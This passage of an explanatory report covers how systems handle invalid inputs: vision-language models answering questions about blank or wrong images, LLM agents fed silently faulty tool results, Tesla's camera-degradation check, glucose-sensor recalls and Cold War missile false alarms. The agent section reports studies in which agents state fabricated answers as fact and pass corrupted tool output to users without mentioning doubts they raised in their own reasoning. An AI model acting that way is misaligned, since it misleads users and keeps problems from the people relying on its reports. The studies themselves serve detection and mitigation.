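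The other part of the explanation is that ordinary training data contain no absent or mismatched images, so nothing in training penalises any particular response to them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap with the images it would expect for the question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

The sum runs over all possible images. If 60% of the photographs that a model associates with questions about moles showed melanoma, the model would diagnose melanoma about 60% of the time when given no photograph. People tend to photograph and publish noteworthy things, so the expected image is more alarming than a typical one. This would explain the bias towards disease in Gemini's answers, though a prompt that requires a diagnosis could also contribute. The researchers assumed that models behave according to this formula and did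 not derive it from the models' internal workings.

The TIDE training method has two stages. In the first, the part of the model that passes image information to the language model learns to match each question with its correct image instead of wrong ones. In the second, each question appears four times, and the model learns to answer normally when given the correct image and to decline when given a black image, a wrong image from the same field, or a wrong image from another field. The 3,000 questions produce 12,000 training examples.

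The table shows the average result of four training runs on the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tested on questions it had not seen.

| Image shown | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Questions wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

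After training, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models. On a separate benchmark with differently constructed mismatches, it fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy on valid images stayed about the same. An automatic judge counted the mirages, and human annotators confirmed only about 60% of those it reported, so the true rates before and after training are probably lower.

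The share of valid questions that the trained models wrongly declined varied a lot and was hard to predict. The four runs on Qwen used the same recipe but declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions. The run with the lowest mirage rate, on the model InternVL3-8B, declined 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The researchers could adjust the balance between wrongly declined questions and mirages after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one case, this cut wrongly declined questions from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

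Further tests showed that the model had to see invalid images during training. Training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%, and teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images hardly helped, with a rate of 77%. Adding black images eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate at 92% on wrong ones. Randomly chosen wrong images worked as well in training as carefully selected ones. The skill also transferred to new subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of training, the average mirage rate on the missing field was 9%, about the same as with all ten included.

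### A gate in front of the model

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and adds a gate that releases or withholds its answer. The gate first checks the pixels. A black image or pure noise lacks the structure of a photograph, so the gate withholds the answer.

For other images, the gate uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text. CLIP divides an image into patches and processes them in layers. At each layer, the gate compares the patches with the question and keeps the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, these matches should become stronger in the later layers. The gate combines four measurements into one score:

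score = 0.5 × final similarity + 0.25 × late similarity + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

Final similarity compares the whole image with the question, and late similarity averages the best patches in the later half of the layers. Gain is the increase from the earlier half to the later half, and slope is the trend across all layers. If the score is too low, the system replies that it cannot answer from the image.

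The test set had 19,004 pairs of questions and images, split equally between pairs with the correct image, a black image, an image from another field and a wrong image from the same field. Under an ordinary prompt, 14 models answered between 76% and 100% of the invalid pairs without expressing doubt. The gate let through about 10% of the invalid pairs. A fuller version, which also uses the model's judgement of the image, let through 8% to 10%, depending on the model.

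The gate recognised black images almost perfectly. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the fuller version had an AUROC of 0.961 for images from another field and 0.876 for wrong images from the same field. The similarity score alone did worse on the same-field images. In one collection of chest X-rays its AUROC was 0.497, no better than chance, so it gives no protection if a hospital system sends another patient's chest X-ray. Comparing the patient number in the image file with the one in the request would be simpler and would probably work better.

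People also find such mismatches difficult. Two annotators assessing answers for the TIDE study disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image from the same field, but on only 13 of 140 with a black image.

Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with several gates on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A gate based on SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, had the same 6% mirage rate as TIDE and declined fewer valid questions (26% against 29%). But the model behind the gate answered 38% of valid questions correctly, against 45% with TIDE. On the other models, TIDE usually had fewer mirages when both methods declined the same share of valid questions. The comparison isn't fully independent, because three researchers worked on both TIDE and the CLIP gate. A gate has the practical advantage of working with commercial models whose weights are secret, and Miah and colleagues' version adds only about 6% to the response time.

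### Agents with faulty tools

A language-model agent calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Each result is an input that may be invalid. *Tools Fail* (2024) drew attention to "silent" errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. Most methods at the time assumed that a failing tool would return an error message. *RITE* (2026), a test for online shopping agents, includes stale data among the silent errors. A price from last week has the same format as today's, so a format check would accept it.

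Agents notice explicit errors far more reliably than silent ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. At these rates, if one result in 100 were silently wrong, only about 2% of the problems agents reported would involve a wrong result. When agents missed a wrong value that contradicted earlier information, they sometimes reconciled the two.

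Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with real files and databases and injected nine types of fault. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and gave a correct answer in 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The type of fault affected the results more than the choice of model. When a tool denied access, the agents tended to report that they had failed. Fabrication was most common with partial data, where up to 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer.

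*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, suggests why. An explicit error leaves the agent with nothing to use, whereas a partial result can still be used in later steps. According to the audit, the tool alone may not be to blame, since the failure may arise anywhere between the agent and the data. For example, a database might label its response as the first 100 of 2,000 records, and a program in between might drop that label. The agent would then receive 100 correct records and no sign that 1,900 were missing.

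Agents may pass on a wrong result even after questioning it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result in more than a third of cases with each tool, and in 68% of cases with web search. They often did so even where they had answered correctly without tools. The models often made more tool calls, and in their written reasoning they sometimes questioned the result or even gave the correct answer. They still gave users the corrupted version, usually without mentioning the conflict.

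Written reasoning seems to help somewhat. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, removing it raised the rate of fabricated answers by 8.3 percentage points. They also added a monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' structured output and gave the agent feedback on what to correct. With the monitor, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

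Like a range check, a monitor can enforce only rules that somebody can write down. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested one on faults copied from real incidents. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers or required fields, but only 6 of 27 in which the corruption was inside plausible text. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them. About two-thirds of those episodes still passed the task-completion test, so a high completion rate doesn't mean the data was correct.

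### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

The evidence suggests that capable models know enough to identify absent, black and obviously unrelated images, but often don't use that knowledge unless something prompts them to. Miah and colleagues asked models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 76% of invalid pairs without expressing doubt under the ordinary prompt, but classified only 15% of them as related under the new one. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 97% and 24%. Neither model received any extra training. The two measures aren't identical, but that can't fully explain such large differences.

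The same prompt did not help every model. BLIP2, a much weaker model, accepted every invalid image, and Phi-3.5-Vision labelled nearly every image unrelated. These models either can't judge whether an image fits a question or can't follow the instruction to do so. A general instruction to abstain reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate to 7%, but the model also declined 38% of valid questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from refusing more often rather than from distinguishing valid images from invalid ones.

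*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found that an older model, LLaVA-1.5, could often say what a dog was lying on, yet agreed when a question wrongly suggested that the dog was on a bed. When the correct answer to a question was no, the model was right only 48% of the time. A small group of its internal units reacted differently when a word in the question had no counterpart in the image. Switching off 900 of these units, about 0.25% of the model's total, reduced accuracy on these questions from 48% to 41.5%, while doubling their activity raised it to only 50.5%. The model therefore had a signal that something was absent and made some use of it, but the signal was too weak to determine the answer.

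A model's confidence is a poor substitute for such a signal. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) replaced images with written descriptions in another test of LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, but the model's confidence did not fall with it, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 9 to 25 percentage points.

Newer and larger models are not reliably better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate fell from 45% with 7 billion parameters to 28% with 72 billion, which is still high. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes produced more mirages than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than the models in that study, still needed an explicit request to check the image.

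Even when explicitly asked, a model may misjudge how much a missing input matters. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the available information. In one task, the models had to name a film's genres from either its poster or a plot summary, and predict what they would answer with both. When the researchers supplied the missing part, the answer changed in a median of 70% of cases. The median rate of predicted changes was no higher than 10% on any of the four tasks.

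The size of this gap depends partly on the method. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, and the prompt allowed the models to repeat their current answer if the missing part would add nothing. When the researchers removed that permission for two of the models, the median rate of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10% to 32%, but most predictions remained too low. Although the question stated that an input was missing, these models did not accurately predict how much their answer depended on it.

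## Records of systems in service

Regulators and operators learn about failures in ordinary use from crash reports, injury reports and logs, which cover only the failures that somebody noticed and passed on. Unlike experiments, these records include harm to real people and faults that no researcher thought to inject.

### Tesla's check for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Its only view of the road comes from cameras. In sun glare, fog or dust, a working camera may send images that show almost nothing of the road. Tesla's degradation detection software is supposed to recognise this and warn the driver, so it is an input check whose fallback is to hand control to the driver.

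Tesla introduced the software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote at the time that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. Glare and fog affect radar much less than cameras, so radar would be most useful in the few minutes when the cameras fail. Those minutes hardly affect an average over all driving, so Musk's claim may still be true of driving as a whole.

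The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, which killed a pedestrian and injured another person, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect that the cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 30 metres in a second, so a warning one second before impact would be nearly useless even to an alert driver. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

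On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary investigation. NHTSA has not established how often the check fails in these vehicles.

Tesla began work on an improved version of the check on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It might not have prevented them, because an earlier warning could still have come too late. When the engineering analysis opened, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency's concern covers both versions of the check.

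During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes in camera images. If so, the technique would make the images valid instead of detecting that they are invalid. It would do little about dense fog or dust, which block the light before it reaches the camera.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to judge its system's check for poor visibility. For each of two versions of the check, it requested the warning threshold and the number of correct warnings, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the system correctly gave no warning. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it appears, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise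 at all.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any tests of the effect on drivers. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is unnecessary but easier to miss, so this change could weaken the fallback even if the detection software improved. The agency also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they had made the system miss more real hazards.

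In one request, NHTSA asked Tesla for all messages, tests and safety assessments related to an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla's engineers tested or concluded.

NHTSA also asked Tesla whether a list of public statements was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, and in another, Musk wrote that it can operate in all conditions. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that the driver must actively supervise. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

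Tesla had until 12 August to respond. The investigation was still open in October, when Digital Trends (2026) reviewed the US inquiries into the company. In November, Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports Tesla's claims that this version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better and adjusts its speed better in bad weather. Neither claim is about how reliably the car recognises that its cameras are impaired.

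Glare may also weaken the fallback, because drivers tend to wear sunglasses in the bright sun that dazzles the outside cameras. Tesla monitors the driver's attention mainly with a camera inside the car, and according to Digital Trends, its owner's manual warns that this monitoring will not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Tesla says version 15 makes the monitoring work more often with sunglasses.

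### What the crash record leaves out

As with the aircraft accidents, the number of crashes is a poor measure of how well the check works, because a crash also requires an obstacle ahead and a driver who reacts too late. To judge it, NHTSA needs to know how often the check missed poor visibility and no crash followed. The agency also asked for FSD's monthly mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

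Nine crashes are also too few to estimate the update's benefit. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with the update affecting anywhere from about 7% to 70% of all such crashes.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Tesla also submitted some crash reports late, which it attributed to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. NHTSA (2025) opened a separate review to find out whether any reports were still missing.

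NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla and of the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the media. None came from consumer complaints, and NHTSA listed no such complaints when it opened the engineering analysis. A driver who sees the danger and brakes in time has no crash to report and may never learn that the check failed. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

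Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings that reported one of Tesla's two driver assistance systems as engaged. Redactions in the filings leave the public with even less information than the agency has, so these crashes can't simply be added to the visibility cases.

A record that an update reached every car does not show that the update works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million US vehicles to strengthen the safeguards against misuse of Autopilot, its other driver assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it. The same question will arise for the camera check if Tesla shows only that it has installed the update.

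### Checks on training data at Google

A company that trains a model on its own data can inspect every record, including those that cause no visible harm. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by Google engineers, describes the Google outage in which an error code of −1 entered a model's training data. The paper is about a system that checks each batch of data before a model learns from it.

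The system works with features, the individual inputs to a model, such as a user's country or the age of a phone. For each feature, it calculates summary statistics, such as the type of value, how often the value is missing, and which values are most common. From an initial batch, it infers a schema, a list of rules that the data should obey. Engineers can correct the schema and add rules, such as a permitted range. The system checks every later batch against the schema and alerts the engineers when the data break a rule. They decide whether to repair the data or change the rule.

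The table shows how this might work for an app store, with invented rules and faults.

| Feature | Rule in the schema | New batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | One of 40 known codes | Some records contain "UK" instead of "GB" | Alert |
| Age of phone | Between 0 and 120 months | Ages arrive in days, up to 3,000 | Alert |
| Last app installed | Present in at least 90% of records | Present in 12% | Alert |
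| Rating | Whole number from 1 to 5 | Every rating is 5 | No alert |

In the last row, every value is permitted, but together the values are implausible. To catch this, the system can also compare how often each value occurs in two batches. One measure is the largest change in any value's share:

d = the largest value of |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of value i in the old batch, and q_i is its share in the new one. If 55% of ratings used to be 5 and now all of them are, d is 45 percentage points, which would trigger an alert if the limit were 5 points. The same comparison could reveal a fault whose error code is also a legitimate value. If −1 normally makes up 1% of a feature's values and a fault raises this to 9%, d is 8 points. If a fault affected only 2% of records, d would stay below the limit.

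An ordinary significance test would be less useful, because with enough data it detects changes that don't matter. Suppose a value's share rises from 10.0% to 10.1% between two batches of 10 million records. The standard error of the difference is about 0.013 percentage points, so the change is more than seven standard errors and almost certainly real, but it may make no practical difference to the model. A limit on the size of the change lets engineers decide how large a change is worth investigating.

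A validation system that infers its rules from data may treat existing faults as normal. If a feature is missing from most of the initial batch, for example, the system may infer that the feature is optional. Comparing the training data with the data the model receives in service can reveal such faults, unless both have the same fault.

The best-known result from a system in service concerns Google Play, Google's app store. Niv Mizrahi, an executive at the health technology company Emedgene, recounts in VentureBeat that validation checks revealed missing features in the store's recommendation system, and that the app install rate rose by 2% after engineers fixed the fault. The case is useful evidence because the fault had made the model less effective without stopping it. But a single success can't show how many other faults the checks missed or how much time engineers spent on false alarms.

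Those false alarms increase with the number of features. If a model has 1,000 features and the check on each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per batch, the checks will produce an average of one false alarm per batch. Engineers may then loosen the rules or stop reading the alerts, and either would let more faults through.

Mizrahi recommends a stricter rule for medical models, which should return no result if any feature lies outside the range seen in training. This rule is easy to implement, and it would have stopped the overheating detector from acting on a reading of 850 °C. But it would also reject some patients whose unusual values are correct. If a model used 200 independent features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid but outside the training range, the rule would reject about 18% of patients whose data contained no error. Doctors may need the most help with those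 patients, though the model is also less reliable for them.

Rejecting data is less disruptive in a training pipeline than in a car, where the driver may have to take over within a second. If a batch fails a check, engineers can usually keep the previous day's model in service while they investigate, though it becomes slightly outdated. Strict checks therefore suit data pipelines, as long as engineers can resolve the alerts before the old model becomes a problem.

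### Glucose sensors that read too low

Many people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor on the arm or abdomen that estimates blood sugar from the fluid around the cells. They use its readings to decide when to eat and how much insulin to inject to lower their blood sugar, so they can't always wait for somebody to investigate a reading.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott announced a correction affecting about 3 million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States. Abbott (2025) said internal tests had found that some sensors might give glucose readings that were too low. It traced the fault to one of several production lines and said it had fixed the problem there. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious category.

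A falsely low blood sugar reading can lead people to treat a problem they don't have. If a person's blood sugar is 180 milligrams per decilitre but the sensor reads 60, they may eat sugar or skip an insulin dose, and their blood sugar then rises further. A person who trusted the reading would keep doing this, like the thermostat with the stuck sensor.

As of 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA's first alert listed 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November. The increase may include new injuries, but publicity about a recall also prompts people to report old ones, and the totals don't separate the two.

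A range check can't solve this problem, because blood sugar can really fall to 60, which is dangerous, and a monitor that rejected such readings would fail to warn people when it did. The usual remedy is to check the reading with a different method, by testing a drop of blood from the finger. Vandhna Sharma, a diabetes specialist quoted in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), advises patients to do this whenever the monitor shows a low value. Abbott's instructions, which are less demanding, call for a blood test when readings don't match symptoms or expectations. But a person whose blood sugar is moderately high may feel nothing unusual and so see no reason to test.

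The comparison also has to allow for delay, because a sensor's reading may lag behind a blood measurement by as much as 15 minutes, according to WTOP. If blood sugar rises by 2 mg/dL every minute after a meal, a working sensor could read 30 mg/dL too low. A single difference of that size doesn't prove that the sensor is faulty, but one that persists when blood sugar is steady is much more suspicious.

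### What an insulin pump does with a false reading

Some people connect the sensor to an insulin pump that adjusts the dose automatically. The pump's software has to act on readings that a person might question. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ+ software predicts blood sugar 30 minutes ahead from the sensor's values, according to the company's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. With a Libre 3 Plus sensor, a pump running this software receives a reading every minute and adjusts the insulin every five minutes, according to the company's announcement about the Canadian version.

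Suppose the sensor reading is 90 and falling by 1 a minute. A straight-line prediction gives 60 in half an hour, so the pump should reduce or stop the insulin. If the sensor is reading 100 too low, the true value is 190 and will still be 160 after half an hour. The pump would then withhold insulin from somebody who needs it. A check on the rate of change would miss this error because the offset is constant.

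Missing readings are easier to handle than false ones. When the sensor has sent nothing for some time, automated pumps generally return to a preset background dose, which is a sensible fallback because it was chosen for that person and doesn't depend on the sensor. A believable false reading does not trigger this fallback. The pump has only one sensor and can't check the reading with a blood test, so it doses as if the reading were true unless the value fails some other check. The FDA's recall instructions also covered people with connected pumps, and told everyone to stop using an affected sensor immediately.

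Stopping insulin in response to a suspected fault can also be dangerous. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin flow. The pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with this fault. Pumps need to check for blockages because a blocked tube can dangerously interrupt treatment, but here the false alarms led to the same interruption.

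The injury count is higher than for the falsely low glucose readings, but this doesn't show that false alarms are more dangerous. The two recalls involve different devices and different numbers of users, and people may report an alarm more readily than a reading they didn't realise was wrong.

### What the injury reports leave out

The FDA describes the injuries and deaths as "associated with" the sensor fault. A report of this kind records a suspected connection. Establishing that the sensor caused the harm would require its readings, details of the treatment and a reliable blood measurement. Many injuries probably go unreported because neither the patient nor the doctor suspects the sensor.

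The geographical distribution is also hard to interpret. When Abbott announced the correction, 57 of the 736 severe events and none of the seven deaths had occurred in the United States. About half of the 3 million affected US sensors had already expired or been used, which gives roughly one reported severe event for every 26,000 expired or used sensors. That rate understates the danger of a faulty sensor, because only some sensors from the production line read too low. Some events may also have gone unreported.

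One US death is the subject of a lawsuit against Abbott. The son of Michael Ford, a man with type 2 diabetes, blames a false reading for his father's death, according to NBC News reporting relayed by the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice in *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!* Ford died eight days before Abbott's announcement, about two days after the date of the count in the FDA's first alert, so his death doesn't contradict that count. However, the total was still seven in January, so either his death had not been added by then or another had been removed. Neither the lawsuit, which is an allegation, nor the official count can establish what caused his death.

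The same article describes a check that worked. Angela Ivery, aged 71, went to an emergency department several times because her monitor warned of low blood sugar, but a finger-prick test there showed that her level was normal. A count of serious injuries could easily omit her case, even though the sensor had probably failed and a second measurement prevented the wrong treatment. To estimate how often people catch the fault, investigators would need to collect such cases as carefully as they collect injuries.

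A separate recall of Libre 3 sensors concerned the opposite error, readings that were too high, which could lead people to take too much insulin and lose consciousness. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* reports two injuries and no deaths. Withholding insulin protects a person whose true glucose level is low but endangers one whose true level is high, so a fallback that is safe for one of these errors may be harmful for the other.

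### What developers have to do

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers can build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guidance requires developers who install a trained model in a larger system to consider erroneous inputs, which may come from noise in other components, a complicated environment or an attacker. Developers must record these inputs, and the wrong outputs they expect from the model, in an "erroneous behaviour log".

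The safety case must then support the claims that monitoring will detect any of these errors that could make the system unsafe, and that the system will respond acceptably, for example by using a redundant component or running in a reduced but safe mode. Developers must also justify their belief that the log is complete enough, because the guidance is to protect against errors they have predicted, and a fault nobody predicted won't be in the log.

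One example in the guidance is a car with a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight. The car monitors the light level and hands control to the driver if it drops too low. Tesla's design is similar, in that a check on viewing conditions is supposed to alert a person. Under AMLAS, the developer would also need evidence that the check detects poor visibility and that the handover leaves the car safe. NHTSA seeks much the same evidence in its questions about missed cases, delays and drivers' reactions.

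Another example, a majority vote over several camera frames, is less convincing as a protection against invalid inputs. If a detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But glare from the sun may spoil all five frames at once, and the vote then adds almost nothing. Developers would need to test the vote on real sequences of bad frames before claiming that it compensates for errors.

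AMLAS is voluntary guidance, so its use of "shall" has no legal force by itself. It also leaves the people responsible for each system to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Developers may achieve this resilience through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". For systems that continue to learn in service, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. The article sets no detection rate or maximum delay, and backups are optional, so developers could comply in different ways.

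The EU postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves their requirements to the EU's vehicle approval rules. The Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provisional approval in April 2026, and Digital Trends expected an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest.

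## How well people catch invalid inputs

Many of the systems described so far rely on a person to catch what their checks miss. Boeing expected 737 MAX crews to recognise a false activation, Air France 447's autopilot handed control to the pilots, and Tesla leaves drivers to take over when the cameras can't see. All three arrangements produced fatal crashes. But people do sometimes recognise a false input, and some of the best-documented cases come from Cold War nuclear early-warning systems.

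### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and his screen showed an alert for a missile launch from the United States. Alerts for four more followed, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

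Stanislav Petrov doubted the alert mainly because it showed only five missiles. Superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, and five missiles could not have crippled the Soviet Union. He also recalls in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. Radar operators told him that they had seen no missiles.

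The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that ground radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. The radar screens would have been empty at first whether or not there was an attack, so an empty screen in the first minute didn't change the odds of one. The number of missiles was informative immediately. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five would then make the odds of a real attack 50 times lower.

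*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a thesis on why people obey or refuse computers, reports that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds over North Dakota as a launch. Petrov was not sure at the time, and later put his chances of being right at 50-50. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded. He also had to set aside his instructions, which were to rely on the computer's readouts, with the radar operators as a support service.

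Petrov's reasoning was sound, but the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is doubtful, because several more levels of command would have assessed the alarm before anyone launched a missile.

### False attacks on American screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collects data from warning satellites and radars. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered raising the alert. William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the conference call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom had wondered how to use the remaining four or five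 minutes. He wrote that he could have put the President on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning system, and its screens showed a mass attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Carter, included with Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The screens showed over 200 missiles from submarines, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites no launches. Officials confirmed that these sensors were working normally, so the lack of detections was evidence against an attack. Two other command centres received some sensor data directly and noticed the contradiction within a minute. Officials took just under six minutes to rule that the attack was false.

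By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), later reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then built a separate test centre to keep test data out of the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

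### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

The next major false alarm came from a message that NORAD continuously sent to check its communication lines. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a failed chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents, which disagree on some details.

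| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, show 2 missiles and then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty officer orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screens show 2,020 missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screens show 200 missiles |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
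| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a higher-level emergency conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific forces' airborne command post takes off |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the staff at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Unlike in a real attack, the satellites and radars detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop in a logical sequence, and the command posts received figures that did not match. At one point, a screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

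Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater accept that the Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference to end the incident and inform everyone. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this far too generous, because the conference led to an aircraft taking off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The criticism is convincing. The staff had recognised the error, but their checklists had no step for declaring the system untrustworthy.

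Starting the bombers' engines is easier to defend. If an unnecessary start does a thousandth as much harm as losing the bombers on the ground, starting them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 1,000. That calculation leaves out how the Soviet Union might have reacted to seeing American forces go on alert. Journalists asked at the time about such a chain reaction, and a defence official could not rule it out.

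The chip failed again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended. Its rule had been to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. After these incidents, the duty officer usually had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

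### Why correct dismissals prove little

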